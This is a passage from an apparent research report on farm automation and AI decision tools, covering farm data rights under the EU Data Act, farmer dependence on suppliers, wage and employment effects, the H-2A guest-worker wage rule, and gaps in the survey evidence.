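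The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected machines a legal right to the data those machines generate. A farmer can get the data from her tractor or milking robot free of charge and have the manufacturer send it to another company, such as an independent adviser or repairer. The manufacturer may use non-personal data only if its contract with her allows it.

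This makes it easier to change suppliers, but the right has gaps. It covers raw data and the information needed to understand it, but not conclusions that a company draws with its own complex software. A farmer could take her soil readings to a competitor, but not necessarily the fertiliser recommendation based on them. Manufacturers can also demand safeguards for trade secrets. Because the rights belong to whoever owns or leases the machine, a farmer who hires a contractor to harvest may still have to negotiate for her own yield map.

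The act also does little to stop a manufacturer from asking for broad permission when it sells the machine. A farmer who clicks "accept" during spring planting gives consent, probably without having read the contract.

Voluntary codes go further in principle. US farm groups and suppliers agreed on a set of data principles in 2014, and European farm organisations and machinery makers signed a code of conduct in 2018. Under both, the farmer should control data from the farm, and suppliers should explain in plain terms what they collect and why. But no regulator enforces the codes, and a farmer whose supplier breaks one usually has to rely on her contract. The weak repair memoranda suggest that such promises do little to help farmers in a dispute.

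### From suggestion to automatic action

Decision software can leave a farmer with anything from full control to almost none. For example, a program that calculates how much nitrogen each part of a wheat field needs may only suggest the amounts. The farmer compares them with her own estimates before setting the spreader, and nothing is spread unless she acts.

The program may instead send a finished map straight to the tractor, making its recommendation the default. The farmer can still change the map, but that now takes effort, and on a busy morning she may not even open it. In the last stage, a sensor on the tractor measures the crop's colour and changes the dose as the tractor moves, so she sees the decisions only afterwards.

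With automatic systems, farmers exercise control mostly by choosing the settings, as the Swedish dairy farmers did when they adjusted their robots' warning levels for individual cows. This works well if the software lets farmers change the settings and explains what each one does. It also matters whether they can undo a mistake, as they can by cancelling the next day's irrigation but not after applying fertiliser.

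So far, AI assistants built on language models mostly give suggestions. A farmer can describe a problem in ordinary words and ask follow-up questions, which is easier than searching through screens of charts. But the answer may be worded just as confidently whether it is based on her own soil tests or on general advice written for another climate. If the company providing the assistant also sells pesticides, it has a financial interest in what the assistant recommends. An assistant with access to ordering or machine-control software could also carry out its own advice, and a farmer who approves ten actions at once has little chance to think about each.

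### Do farmers follow the advice?

The farmers in the studies described earlier mostly adjusted the advice their tools gave them. The orchard manager didn't trust his cameras' fruit counts as they stood, but he used them after cutting them by 14%. People on smaller farms in the UK and Australia also combined the tools with their own knowledge. Where a farm pays an adviser to handle the data, the adviser can catch mistakes that a busy farmer would miss, but may also just pass on the software's recommendations for the farmer to follow.

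These are interviews, so they don't show how often farmers accept, change or ignore a recommendation. They are also weak evidence of how people will treat advice from a language model.

Changing the software's advice does not prove good judgement either. Suppose the software picks the right dose for 90 of a field's 100 zones. A farmer changes 20 zones, correcting eight of the ten mistakes but spoiling 12 good doses, which leaves 86 right. If she instead changes ten zones, correcting eight mistakes and spoiling two good doses, 96 are right. When all mistakes are equally harmful, her changes help only if more than half of them correct an error.

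To do that, a farmer needs to know her fields well, and she may get less practice once the software makes the routine decisions. None of these studies measured farmers' judgement before and after they started using the software, so this loss is still a prediction. A farmer can keep in practice by choosing the dose herself on only a few strips of each field. Comparing yields at harvest also lets her find out whether the software is worth paying for.

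### Which farmers become dependent

Critics say that farmers who buy these systems become dependent on suppliers and lenders, while many farmers say they feel freer, and they can both be right. The Norwegian dairy farmers with milking robots had gained control over their day, but they depended on technicians and had a loan to repay. Farmers depended on banks and dealers long before tractors had software, but a supplier can now keep control of parts of a machine after selling it.

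Debt makes this dependence harder to escape. A farmer who is unhappy with a supplier can sell the machine, but may get less for it than she owes. Loan payments are due even when a fault has stopped the machine. On dairy farms, the pressure to repay loans has pushed families to add cows. There is much less evidence for the fear that lenders will demand access to farm data and use it to dictate what farmers grow.

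Large farms buy more of this technology but can also protect themselves better. A farm with three combines can keep harvesting when one stops, and a fleet owner can pay a mechanic to learn the repair software. Fixed fees also cost large farms less per acre. If a repair licence cost $1,000 a year, it would add $2 an acre on a 500-acre farm and 20 cents on a 5,000-acre one. Large customers can bargain over contracts, while a small farmer usually has to accept the standard terms. But many small farms have older machinery that any local mechanic can repair. Some farmers want new machines that are as easy to repair, and 404 Media has reported booming demand for a tractor without the electronics.

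Contract growers start with less control than other farmers. In the US chicken industry, a grower typically owns the barns and owes money on them, while a processing company owns the birds, supplies the feed and sets many of the conditions for raising them. Climate sensors give an independent farmer more information for her own decisions, but on a contract farm they may let the company check the grower's decisions. If the company requires the sensors, the grower may have to borrow to pay for them. Her position is then closer to the tracked greenhouse worker's than to that of the dairy farmer who bought a robot, though unlike the greenhouse worker she also has debt to repay.

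Before buying a machine, farmers can find out how dependent it would make them on its supplier. They can ask whether it will run for a week without a connection to the supplier, whether a local mechanic can clear its fault codes, and whether another company's software can open its maps.

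## Pay and employment

Automation can reduce the number of jobs for hired workers, because farmers often pay for new machines with what they save on wages. But a farm that needs less work for each tonne can also grow more, and one that was already short of workers may not have to dismiss anyone. Economists disagree about how these effects balance out, and most of their evidence comes from machines without AI.

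### How much output has to grow

Suppose a vegetable farm harvests 1,000 tonnes a year and each tonne takes ten hours of work, for a total of 10,000 hours. If a machine cuts the work by 40%, to six hours per tonne, the farm has to harvest 1,667 tonnes (10,000 ÷ 6), or 67% more, to provide as many hours as before. The same calculation applies to milking robots and growing herds.

If a machine saves 40% of the labour needed per tonne of a crop, output has to grow by about two-thirds to keep total working hours the same. A single farm might grow that much by taking customers from its neighbours, but their workers would then lose hours, so the industry as a whole has to find new buyers. If labour makes up 40% of the cost of the crop, the saving reduces the total cost by 16%, before the farm pays for the machine. Even if growers passed all of that on to shoppers, people would have to buy about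 4% more for every 1% fall in price, and they rarely respond to food prices that strongly.

The United States imports 60% of its fresh fruit and 35% of its fresh vegetables, according to *DOL Reduces Wages for H-2A Workers* (Martin, 2025). If machines made American fruit cheaper, farms could grow more of it by replacing some imports, even if people ate no more fruit. Some of the jobs this saved on American farms would come at the expense of pickers in Mexico or Peru.

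### Scarcity, subsidies and wages

The reason a farm buys a machine also affects what happens to its workers. Suppose a grower needs 100 pickers but only 70 apply. A machine that does the work of 30 lets her bring in the whole crop without dismissing anyone. If she already has 100 pickers and a government grant makes the same machine cheap, 30 of them may lose their jobs. They would then compete for work on nearby farms, which could push wages down there.

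Even in a labor shortage, the machine can keep wages from rising. Without it, the first grower would have had to raise pay to attract the missing 30 pickers, and the other 70 would probably have got the raise too. Those 70 keep their jobs but lose some of the bargaining power that the shortage gave them.

Ray, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Farm Labor Scarcity and its Uneven Impacts on U.S. Crop Producers*, built a model that separates these effects. In it, the percentage change in the labour a farm uses is approximately:

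change in labour = output growth − productivity growth − σ × (wage growth − productivity growth − crop price growth)

Productivity here means how much each hour of labour contributes to the crop. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily farms can switch between labour and other inputs, such as machinery, when their relative costs change. Suppose productivity rises by 10%, σ is 0.5, and output, wages and crop prices stay the same. The farm needs 10% less labour for the same crop, but because each hour is now better value, it uses 5% more labour in place of other inputs. Employment therefore falls by 5%, and the farm would have to produce 5% more of the crop to prevent that.

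Ray and colleagues estimated how rising labour productivity affected wages and employment in nine farming regions between 2002 and 2017. In the region that includes much of the country's fruit and vegetable growing, a 1% rise in productivity reduced wages by about 1% and employment by 1.05%. In the grain-growing Midwest, the same rise reduced wages by 0.3% and employment by 1.2%. These simulated effects hold everything else constant. Workers' actual pay did not necessarily fall, because a shrinking workforce was pushing wages up at the same time. In the model, if the supply of farm workers fell by 1% a year for ten years, fruit and vegetable growers would pay 11.1% more for labour and grain growers 6.1% more.

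These results count against the upgrading view that workers will share in higher productivity. But they come from a model of crop farms and leave out the packing and repair jobs that Hill and colleagues include in their more optimistic account. Both the model and their account could be right if wages grew more slowly in the fields while better jobs appeared elsewhere. The evidence on who gets the new jobs suggests that they would often go to people other than the field workers.

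Higher productivity clearly could raise pay in at least one case. *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* cites research on California's harvest shortages, which found that what an extra worker picked was worth too little for growers to offer a wage that would attract more people. A machine that helped each person pick more would let those growers raise wages and hire more workers.

### Why growers may buy the wrong machines

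Hamilton, Richards and colleagues (2022) argue in *Farm labor productivity and the impact of mechanization* that such a machine is a complement to labour, and that growers may have too little reason to buy it. They consider farms large enough to influence wages, unlike a simple model in which every farm can hire as many people as it likes at the going wage. A farm that large has to offer higher pay to attract more pickers, and it generally has to pay its existing crew the higher rate too.

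For example, suppose a grower employs 50 pickers at $18 an hour, and each additional picker means raising everyone's wage by 10 cents. She can choose between two machines:

- **A robot that replaces ten pickers.** It saves their wages, $180 an hour. With only 40 pickers to attract, she can also pay each of them $1 less, which saves another $40. The robot is therefore worth $220 an hour to her, even though it replaces only $180 of labour.
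- **A harvest aid that makes it worthwhile to hire ten more pickers.** She has to pay all 60 of them $19 an hour. The ten new pickers cost $190, but she also pays $50 more to the original crew. If the extra fruit is worth $220 after she has paid for the machine, she won't buy it, because her wage bill rises by $240.

In both cases, the grower's decision depends partly on money that only moves between her and her workers. The $40 she saves with the robot comes out of the remaining pickers' pay, and the $50 that deters her from buying the harvest aid would have gone to workers as a raise. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that farmers who can set wages buy more than the cost-minimising amount of machinery when it replaces labour, and less when it complements labour. A grant for harvest aids could offset this underinvestment, while a grant for robots that replace pickers would add to the overinvestment.

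How far the argument applies depends on how much power growers have over wages. A farm surrounded by competitors has little, because its pickers can work for another farm nearby. A farm has more power over guest workers who can't change employers, but a legal minimum wage may stop it from paying them less after it buys a robot.

Hamilton and colleagues tested part of their theory on a large strawberry farm in central California, where crews used harvest aids that were not autonomous. Pickers work in crews and tend to adjust to each other's pace, so simply comparing output with and without the aid could have credited the machine with gains that came from crew members spurring each other on. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to separate the effect of the crew from that of the aid. They found that the aids complemented labour, which could help explain why strawberry growers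 have mechanised so slowly.

That finding comes from one farm and doesn't show that the pickers earned more or that the farm hired more of them. A machine that makes workers more valuable can still reduce the number a farm needs. The carrying robots that Peng and colleagues tested, for instance, raised harvesting efficiency by about 10%, so harvesting the same field would take about 9% fewer hours. The robots would increase employment only if the farm planted more or had been leaving fruit unpicked.

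How much a picking aid raises a picker's pay depends on the piece rate. A picker who fills nine trays an hour at $2.20 each earns $19.80 an hour. If the aid lets her fill 9.9 trays, she earns $21.78. If the grower then cuts the rate to $2, she is back to $19.80 and the grower keeps the whole gain. Braverman described employers doing this with steelworkers' bonuses. Growers who are competing for pickers have a reason not to cut the rate.

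### The tomato harvester

The California tomato harvester is the best-known case of a machine replacing farm workers. In the early 1960s, crews picked nearly all the state's canning tomatoes by hand. Many of the pickers were Mexican guest workers in the Bracero programme, which the US government ended in 1964. Engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had been developing the harvester alongside a firm tomato that ripened all at once. By 1967, machines harvested about 80% of the acreage grown for processing.

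Over the following decades, the field labour needed for each tonne of tomatoes fell by 92%. People rode on the early machines to sort the fruit, and electronic sorters later replaced many of them. California's harvest grew from about 2 million tons in 1960 to more than 10 million by the late 1990s. With five times the crop and 8% of the labour per tonne, field work would still have fallen to about 40% of its earlier level.

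Supporters of the harvester argued that the larger crop created jobs in canneries and trucking, and that without the machine much of the industry would have moved to Mexico. If they were right about Mexico, many of the field jobs would have disappeared anyway, and the machine saved the cannery jobs that depended on a local crop. Critics replied that the canneries did not necessarily hire the people who lost field work. Canneries also need most of their workers during the harvest, so a picker couldn't make up for lost summer work by canning in winter.

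The two sides disagree about what would have happened without the machine, so counting both kinds of job would not settle the dispute. In 1970, the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler estimated that the gains were large enough to compensate displaced workers for their lost wages and still leave society better off, but nobody had to pay the workers. In 1979, California Rural Legal Assistance, which represents farm workers, sued the university, alleging that its publicly funded research on mechanisation favoured large farming businesses. The university won on appeal in 1989.

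The harvester is also an example of how growers can respond to a labour shortage without raising pay. In a 2018 study of the end of the Bracero programme, Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel compared states that had depended heavily on the programme with states that had not. They found no detectable increase in the wages or employment of domestic farm workers. They inferred that farms had switched to machines and to crops that needed less labour.

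Tomatoes were unusually well suited to mechanisation because a suitable machine was nearly ready and canneries could use firm fruit with a few blemishes. A grower of fresh strawberries who lost the same share of her workers might have had to raise wages or stop growing the crop. *Mechanized Agriculture* (2015) argues that changes in minimum wages or immigration policy lead to mechanisation in higher-value crops, where machines typically replace harvest workers.

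### Two causal studies of older machinery

Researchers can avoid much of the selection bias in comparisons between farms by randomly choosing which farms get help to mechanise, or by using a rule that makes labour more expensive for some farms than for similar ones nearby. Two studies took these approaches, but neither was about AI.

Caunedo and Kala (2021, *Mechanizing Agriculture*) ran a randomised trial in India that gave some farmers subsidies to rent equipment. These farmers used more machinery in the early stages of growing a crop, but most of the labour savings came in later stages, which they had not mechanised. Timing only the mechanised task would therefore have missed most of the saving.

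Among family members, those who supervised hired workers saved the most labour. Hiring takes up time that is easy to overlook, because the farmer or a relative has to check that the work is done properly. As these families spent less time supervising, their income from work outside farming rose. The families in this trial used machines to reduce the need for supervision, whereas employers on the farms described earlier used electronic monitoring to make it cheaper.

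Caunedo and Kala used a model to estimate that the change was worth as much to farmers as a 7.6% increase in consumption, with two thirds of the gain coming from leisure. This supports the relief view for people who run farms. But the estimate covers farming households, so it doesn't show whether the workers they used to supervise became better or worse off.

*Visa Regulations, Agricultural Employment, and Productivity* (Valencia, 2025) studies the minimum wage for seasonal guest workers on H-2A visas in the United States. For decades the government set different minimums for different regions, so neighbouring counties across a state line could have different rates. Valencia compared such pairs using five farm censuses from 2002 to 2022. When the guest-worker minimum rose by 1%, the value of farm machinery rose by about 1.2%, mainly in counties that grew labour-intensive crops. The number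 of machines did not clearly increase, so farms may have bought more expensive machines rather than more of them.

Valencia concludes that higher guest-worker wages did not affect farm payrolls or employment, but the results do not rule out a small loss of jobs. For a 1% higher wage, they are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.5% in the number of hired workers to a rise of about 2%, so a large loss is unlikely.

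Some of the other estimates look too large for wages to be the only cause. For instance, a 1% higher minimum wage for guest workers went with 4.6% higher crop sales. That minimum was based on the region's average farm wage in the previous year, so a farming boom could have raised wages, sales and machinery purchases together. Comparing neighbouring counties reduces this problem but may not remove it. Still, the link between wages and machinery fits the reasons growers give for buying machinery.

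### What farm workers earn

U.S. farms directly employed about 637,000 workers in April 2025 and paid them an average of $19.52 an hour, according to USDA NASS's *April Hired Workers Up 3%; Gross Wage Rate Increased 3%* (2025). Field workers averaged $18.58. In January 2025, livestock workers averaged $18.15, according to USDA NASS's *Farm Labor* (2025). These are among the last figures from the Farm Labor Survey, which the USDA discontinued in August 2025.

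In 2024, crop and livestock workers who did not supervise others earned $18.12 an hour, about 60% of the $30.13 that comparable workers outside farming earned, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Real wages for U.S. nonsupervisory farm and nonfarm workers, 1990–2024*. Adjusted for inflation, these farmworkers' wages grew 1.9% a year over the previous ten years, compared with 1.2% a year since 1990. The figures leave out workers hired through contractors.

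Growers and worker advocates describe this growth differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Rising Agricultural Wages* reports that farm wages slightly more than doubled from 2005 to 2024, while private-sector wages as a whole rose to 1.7 times their 2005 level. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that argues for higher pay for low-wage workers, says farm wages grew almost exactly as fast as those of other low-wage workers over 20 years. Both can be true if low-paid workers in general got larger percentage raises than better-paid ones. In that case, much of the increase may have come from a tight market for low-paid work, and farm machinery may have played no part.

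### The cut in guest-worker pay

The Labor Department approved a record 398,258 H-2A guest-worker jobs in the 2025 fiscal year (Wallace, 2026, *Trump's farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year*). Employers must pay H-2A workers at least the adverse effect wage rate, or another legal minimum if it is higher. The rate is meant to stop growers from using guest workers to undercut local workers. For most of the time since 1987, it equalled the average wage of field and livestock workers in the Farm Labor Survey.

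On 2 October 2025, the department replaced this with a much lower rate. It switched to a survey that mostly covers employers outside farming and divided the jobs into two tiers. For entry-level jobs, which it expected to make up 92% of the total, it set the minimum at about the 17th percentile, so roughly 17% of the workers in the data earned less. It also let employers pay guest workers less because they provide free housing. *Potential Wage Bill Implications of the New AEWR Methodology for H-2A Workers* (Rutledge, Martin and colleagues, 2026) puts this reduction at $1 to $3 an hour. About two thirds of the workers in the occupations used to set the new rates are hand packers, most of them in warehouses unrelated to farming.

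The department estimated that the change would transfer about $2.5 billion a year from workers to employers. Rutledge and colleagues put the figure at $1.5 billion, or 22% of the guest-worker wage bill, because many states have their own minimum wages that keep pay from falling as far. Their estimate assumes that farms pay the lowest legal rate and hire the same number of people, but the researchers expect many growers to keep paying experienced workers more so that they come back.

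Local workers could lose pay too. The Economic Policy Institute's *Trump's new H-2A wage rule will radically cut the wages* cites research by Rutledge and others that found a 10% higher minimum wage for guest workers raised other US farm workers' wages by almost 2.8%. The institute applied the same relationship in reverse and estimated that the rule could cost those workers at least $2.7 billion a year. That estimate may be too high in the short run, because employers seldom cut the pay of existing workers. As the institute acknowledges, they may instead freeze wages and let inflation reduce their value.

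The United Farm Workers union and 18 farm workers challenged the rule, and on 26 August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled it unlawful. Wallace reports that the judge found the department had not reasonably considered whether such low rates protected US workers, and had improperly skipped public comment. But the judge left the lower rates in place until the department could replace them, so that the programme would still have rates. The department has until 30 December 2026 to issue a new formula. If it misses the deadline, the rates from before the rule return.

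Growers may also have to make up the difference for work done since 2 September 2026. The U.S. Department of Labor told employers in *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) that they don't owe back pay yet and that it would oppose any requirement to impose it. It also told them to keep their workers' contact details up to date in case they owe it later. A national association of farm employers said the ruling revived an "existential threat" to farmers, according to Western Ag Network's *Trump Administration's H-2A Farmworker Wage Rule Struck Down by Federal Judge* (2026).

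### Would cheaper guest workers slow automation?

A machine that replaces labour is worth less when labour is cheaper. The table shows how much a hypothetical machine would save in a year if it replaced 4,000 hours of guest-worker labour. It uses the lowest hourly rates that Rutledge and colleagues give for each state before and after the 2025 rule.

| State | Minimum in 2025 | Minimum under the new rule | Yearly saving before | Yearly saving after |
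|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | $19.97 | $16.90 | $79,880 | $67,600 |
| Washington | $19.82 | $17.13 | $79,280 | $68,520 |
| North Dakota | $19.21 | $11.04 | $76,840 | $44,160 |
| Florida | $16.23 | $15.00 | $64,920 | $60,000 |

If the machine cost $300,000, a grower in North Dakota would have earned that back in about four years under the old rate but would need almost seven under the new one. In California, the time would rise only from 3.8 to 4.4 years, because the state minimum wage limits the pay cut. The comparison leaves out interest and repairs, as well as the travel and housing costs a farm saves when it needs fewer guest workers.

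Philip Martin, an agricultural economist who has studied farm labour for decades, thinks the lower rates could lead growers to build housing for guest workers instead of buying machines. He compares this with the mid-1950s, when the government relaxed the Bracero programme's rules and the number of workers doubled within a few years. He made the argument in an article for the Center for Immigration Studies, which campaigns for less immigration, but his reasoning doesn't depend on the group's aims. The Labor Department expects the programme to grow to more than 500,000 jobs by 2030.

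Valencia's estimate supports the same conclusion. If the effect were equally large when wages fell, a 10% lower guest-worker wage would eventually reduce the value of farm machinery by about 12% in the counties studied. But the estimate comes from a period when wages were mostly rising. Farms that already own machines are unlikely to scrap them when wages fall, so lower wages would mainly affect what they buy next.

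Uncertainty may delay purchases as much as the lower rates do. A grower deciding in December 2026 doesn't know whether next season's minimum will be close to the current rate or the old one, or whether she will owe back pay. The machine might last ten years, and the wage rule could change several times in that time. The Farm Labor Survey itself has been unstable. The USDA also tried to cancel it in 2011 and 2020 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

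A higher minimum wage raises workers' pay now but gives growers more reason to automate, as the farm workers surveyed in North Carolina expected. A lower minimum wage protects hand-picking jobs partly by making them worse paid. It also gives growers less reason to use harvest aids, because each hour of picking time saved saves them less in wages.

### Pay on farms with milking robots

There is very little direct evidence on what happens to hired workers' pay after a farm automates, and some of the best comes from dairy farms. US dairies generally can't use the H-2A programme because they need workers all year round, so a shortage of milkers gives them a stronger reason to consider robots.

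*Automatic Milking Systems* (Gutiérrez-Li, Melo and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of dairy farmers in Wisconsin and Minnesota with 665 valid responses. Farms with milking robots employed far fewer full-time workers from outside the family. Among farms that milked three or more times a day, those with robots had about three such workers, compared with about 15 on those without. The number grew with herd size on farms without robots but stayed at about three or four in almost every size group on farms with them, perhaps because a few people can maintain the system however many cows it milks.

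Farms with robots also relied more on part-time workers, but the owner of the Ontario farm described earlier replaced part-time milkers with full-time staff. Farms with robots can therefore have steadier jobs or shorter hours, depending on how the owner reorganises the remaining work.

Hourly wages had risen more in recent years on farms with robots than on farms without them, but this varied by herd size. Wages rose more on farms with robots in herds of up to 100 cows and of 500 to 999, but less in herds of 101 to 499 and of 1,000 or more. Only about 6% of respondents, or roughly 40 farms, used robots, so each size group may have included only a few of them. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

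The survey also compares different farms at one time, so selection bias may explain part of the difference in wage growth. A change in the mix of workers can also raise the average wage. A dairy that employs six milkers at $17 an hour and two herd managers at $24 pays an average of $18.75. If robots replace five of the milkers, the average rises to $21.67 without anyone getting a raise. To find out whether automation raises pay, researchers would need the wages of the same people before and after.

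Canadian research cited by Gutiérrez-Li and colleagues found that milking work fell by 62% after farms installed robots, but the number of employees fell only slightly. Employees may have moved to other tasks, or family members may have done most of the milking before. A large saving on one task doesn't necessarily lead to an equally large loss of jobs.

### The missing evidence on people who leave

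No study seems to have tracked what farm workers earned after a robot or AI system replaced them. Such evidence would help test the upgrading view, which predicts higher wages for workers who stay and better work elsewhere for those who leave. There are credible accounts of more varied and skilled jobs, but the claim about pay rests mainly on economic reasoning. Rising farm wages don't confirm it, because a labour shortage would raise them with or without machines, and Ray and colleagues' model suggests that wages might have risen faster without the gains in productivity.

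Workers who leave probably fare very differently. A local tractor driver in a district short of drivers might find a similar job within a week, while an older picker with little English may find only harder or less regular work. Averaging their outcomes would hide the picker's loss, and interviews limited to people still on the farm would leave out both workers.

Job losses among guest workers are even easier to miss. A grower who buys a machine can request 20 workers the following spring instead of 50, without dismissing anyone. The other 30 stay home in Mexico or Guatemala without the season's wages their families were counting on, and US unemployment figures don't include them.

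## Where the evidence is thin and what studies would settle it

Researchers know much less about hired workers than about the farmers who buy machines, and much less about field machines than about milking robots. Martin and colleagues reviewed 90 publications, and 60 of them covered only milking robots.

### What researchers have measured

The tables show what kind of evidence exists from working farms. "Measured" means researchers counted the outcome or surveyed people about it, even if the study was weak. "Interviews" means the evidence is accounts from workers, farmers or sellers. "Unstudied" means there seems to be no research, although small studies are easy to miss. Injury covers accidents and lasting pain, so tests of posture alone don't count. For operators, autonomy includes control over their machines, and income includes the farm's costs, output and profit.

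| Farm operators | Hours | Stress | Injury | Autonomy | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milking robots | Measured | Measured | Measured | Interviews | Measured |
| Self-steering and driverless tractors | Interviews | Interviews | Unstudied | Interviews | Measured |
| Camera-guided sprayers and weeders | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied | Interviews | Measured |
| Harvest aids | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied | Measured |
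| Output tracking | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied | Interviews | Interviews |

| Hired workers | Hours | Stress | Injury | Autonomy | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milking robots | Interviews | Interviews | Interviews | Interviews | Measured |
| Self-steering and driverless tractors | Unstudied | Interviews | Unstudied | Interviews | Unstudied |
| Camera-guided sprayers and weeders | Interviews | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied | Unstudied |
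| Harvest aids | Interviews | Interviews | Unstudied | Interviews | Interviews |
| Output tracking | Interviews | Interviews | Interviews | Measured | Interviews |

Researchers have measured seven of the 25 outcomes for operators but only two for hired workers. Outside the dairy barn, the measured outcomes for operators all concern money. Both results for hired workers are weak. One comes from a survey that included about 40 US dairy farms with robots, and the other from 68 tracked workers in Ontario who said whether tracking made them work faster.

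Studies have compared the profitability of milking robots and conventional milking, but their results conflict. In Martin and colleagues' review, some found robots more profitable, some less profitable, and others found no significant difference.

Applying findings about milking robots to other machines is also risky. Martin and colleagues point out that a robot's effects depend on whether it moves, whether it runs continuously and who works with it. A milking robot stays in one place, runs day and night, and usually belongs to a family that works beside it, whereas a harvest platform moves through a field for a few weeks with a hired crew on board. The crew won't get alarms at night, but they can't choose to run the machine below capacity to make their lives easier, as one Norwegian dairy farmer did with a milking robot.

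### Why the gaps exist

Most research on farm robots measures how well the machines perform. In Martin and colleagues' review, 57% of the publications dealt with technical or economic performance, and most treated people's work as a side issue. Engineers testing a tray-carrying robot have to count the trays, but they can publish without checking whether the pickers have back pain. Social scientists did little research on the subject before the 2010s.

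Research on farm health has a similar gap. *Automation, Climate Change, and the Future of Farm Work* found that studies tend to examine automation and climate change separately, but a picker keeping up with a conveyor in a heatwave faces both at once.

Many of the machines are also too new for anyone to know their long-term effects. Back and shoulder problems can take years to develop, and few farms have used picking robots for even one full season. A five-year study would capture more of the harm, but the manufacturer might have replaced the model by the time the results came out.

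Seasonal workers are hard to study for other reasons. They may stay only a few weeks, speak a language the researchers don't, and live in their employer's housing. The number of US guest workers has quadrupled since 2013, and they now make up about a sixth of the farm workforce, according to Farm Policy News' *H-2A Guest Farmworker Certifications up 17% So Far in 2026* (2026). Researchers who ask growers for permission to interview workers are likely to reach the better employers, because growers who break the law have good reason to refuse.

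Workers may also be afraid to report problems to a researcher who reached them through their employer. In Eurofound's *European Working Conditions Survey 2024*, 25% of women and 21% of men at work in the EU said they would be afraid to ask for better working conditions. This fear was more common in lower-skilled occupations.

### What official surveys ask

Governments survey farms about their machines and workers about their jobs, but they seldom link the two sets of data. In the United States, the main source on field workers has been the National Agricultural Workers Survey (NAWS). It completed 73,909 interviews with workers between 1989 and 2022, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *NAWS Public Access Data 1989-2022* (2024).

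The U.S. Department of Labor's list of core questions for the National Agricultural Workers Survey (NAWS) covers pay, piece rates, safety training, and each worker's main crop and task, but not machines or electronic monitoring. Other federal agencies have paid for extra questions on injuries, pesticides and mental health. The survey seems to have come closest to technology with questions on digital literacy, which the Department's *NAWS Justification* proposed in 2015, but digital literacy doesn't indicate whether someone has worked near a robot.

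The survey also missed many of the workers whom automation affects. Its 2022 data left out livestock workers and guest workers on H-2A visas, according to KFF, a health policy research organisation. This excluded hired milkers and the field workers least free to change employers. The U.S. Department of Labor planned to include farms that employ only H-2A workers, according to its *National Agricultural Workers Survey* (2024).

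Less than a year later, the government cancelled the survey (Rerucha, 2025, *U.S. Department of Labor suspends farm labor survey*). It had cost about $4.7 million a year. In American Community Media's *Flying Blind*, the farm-labour researcher Edward Kissam links the decision to a wider push to save money by relying on administrative records. Such records can show a picker's earnings but not whether the conveyor moved too fast for her.

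The Farm Labor Survey, which the USDA discontinued in 2025, asked 18,000 farm operators about the number of workers they employed, their hours and their wages, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *USDA ends the Agricultural (Farm) Labor Survey*. NASS's *2025 October Labor Survey Info Sheet* (2025) required farms to classify each worker by the job they had hired that person to do. A farm that hired someone to pick and later put them in charge of a machine could therefore still report that person as a picker.

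The European Working Conditions Survey comes closer to what is needed, because it collects data on technology and job quality from the same people. Eurofound interviewed 36,644 workers in 35 countries for the survey in 2024. In the EU, 40% said technology had added tasks to their job, and 30% said it had removed some. The survey also covers software that allocates tasks, sets schedules or monitors performance, according to Eurofound's overview report.

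Few of the people interviewed work on farms. Eurofound's *Agriculture sector* (2014) reports that an earlier round reached 1,293 agricultural workers across 34 countries, or about 38 per country. If one in ten had worked with a robot, that would have been about four people per country. The interviews take place at home or somewhere neutral, which should help people speak freely. But interviewers use only the country's national languages, so a Romanian picker in Germany is unlikely to take part.

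Averages for agriculture also mix farmers with their employees. In 2024, 77% of agricultural teams divided up their tasks themselves, the highest share of any sector. Farm families who work for themselves probably account for much of this. But agricultural employees had fewer chances than those in finance or education to help improve how their workplace was run.

The European Commission's AIM-WORK survey is a better model for studying tracked workers. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) presents its results for 70,316 people in all 27 EU countries. About 7% of EU workers had jobs in which digital tools tracked their location and software directed their work. These workers tended to have more stress and less autonomy.

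If 3% of the people surveyed worked on farms, there would be about 2,100 of them, probably enough for a rough comparison of tracked and untracked workers. But the survey was done by calling randomly chosen mobile numbers, so it would miss seasonal workers who kept their number from home.

### Connecting machines with workers

To link machines to jobs, statisticians need to know which farm each person works on. The EU's 2023 farm survey collected figures on labour and machinery, so it could show whether farms with robots use less labour, but not whether their workers are stressed. The Nordic countries keep registers that link employees' pay to their employers. Statisticians there could add farm records on machinery and follow the same workers' pay before and after a farm installed a robot.

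The American survey could have made the connection more simply. Its interviewers contacted each employer before speaking to the workers and already had a short set of questions for the employer. Two more, about the farm's machines and how it tracked output, would have been enough.

Anyone who wants to revive the survey will have to compete for money. The American Statistical Association's *2026 Midyear Update* (2026) reports that US statistical agencies have substantially fewer staff and less purchasing power than in early 2025.

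### How a study can get the wrong answer

Selection bias can make robots seem to reduce farmers' stress when they don't. Suppose the owners of well-run dairies average 15 on a stress scale and buy robots, while the owners of struggling dairies average 18 and don't. Even if the robots have no effect, a later survey will find that farmers with robots score three points lower. Researchers can avoid this mistake by measuring both groups before anyone buys a robot.

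When a farm expands as it automates, its total hours can hide the labor saved, as in the earlier example of the family that added cows when it bought a milking robot. A study should therefore report both total hours, which matter to the people doing the work, and hours per cow or acre, which show how much labor the machine saves.

Surveys of current users miss people who had a bad experience and left. If 100 farmers buy a robot and 20 later get rid of it, 60 of the remaining 80 might say they are satisfied. That is 75% of current users, but the rate among all buyers could be as low as 60%. Similarly, suppose a crew of 30 loses 10 people after a harvest aid arrives, and 14 of the remaining 20 say their job has improved. A survey of the current crew would find that 70% report an improvement, but those 14 workers are fewer than half of the original crew.

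Farmers can also overestimate how much time a machine saves because they misremember their hours before they bought it. A farmer who used to work 60 hours a week may remember it as 65. If he now works 58 hours, he will report a saving of seven hours when the real saving is two. Someone who has borrowed heavily for a machine has a reason to remember the work before it as worse than it was. A work diary kept before the purchase would correct this.

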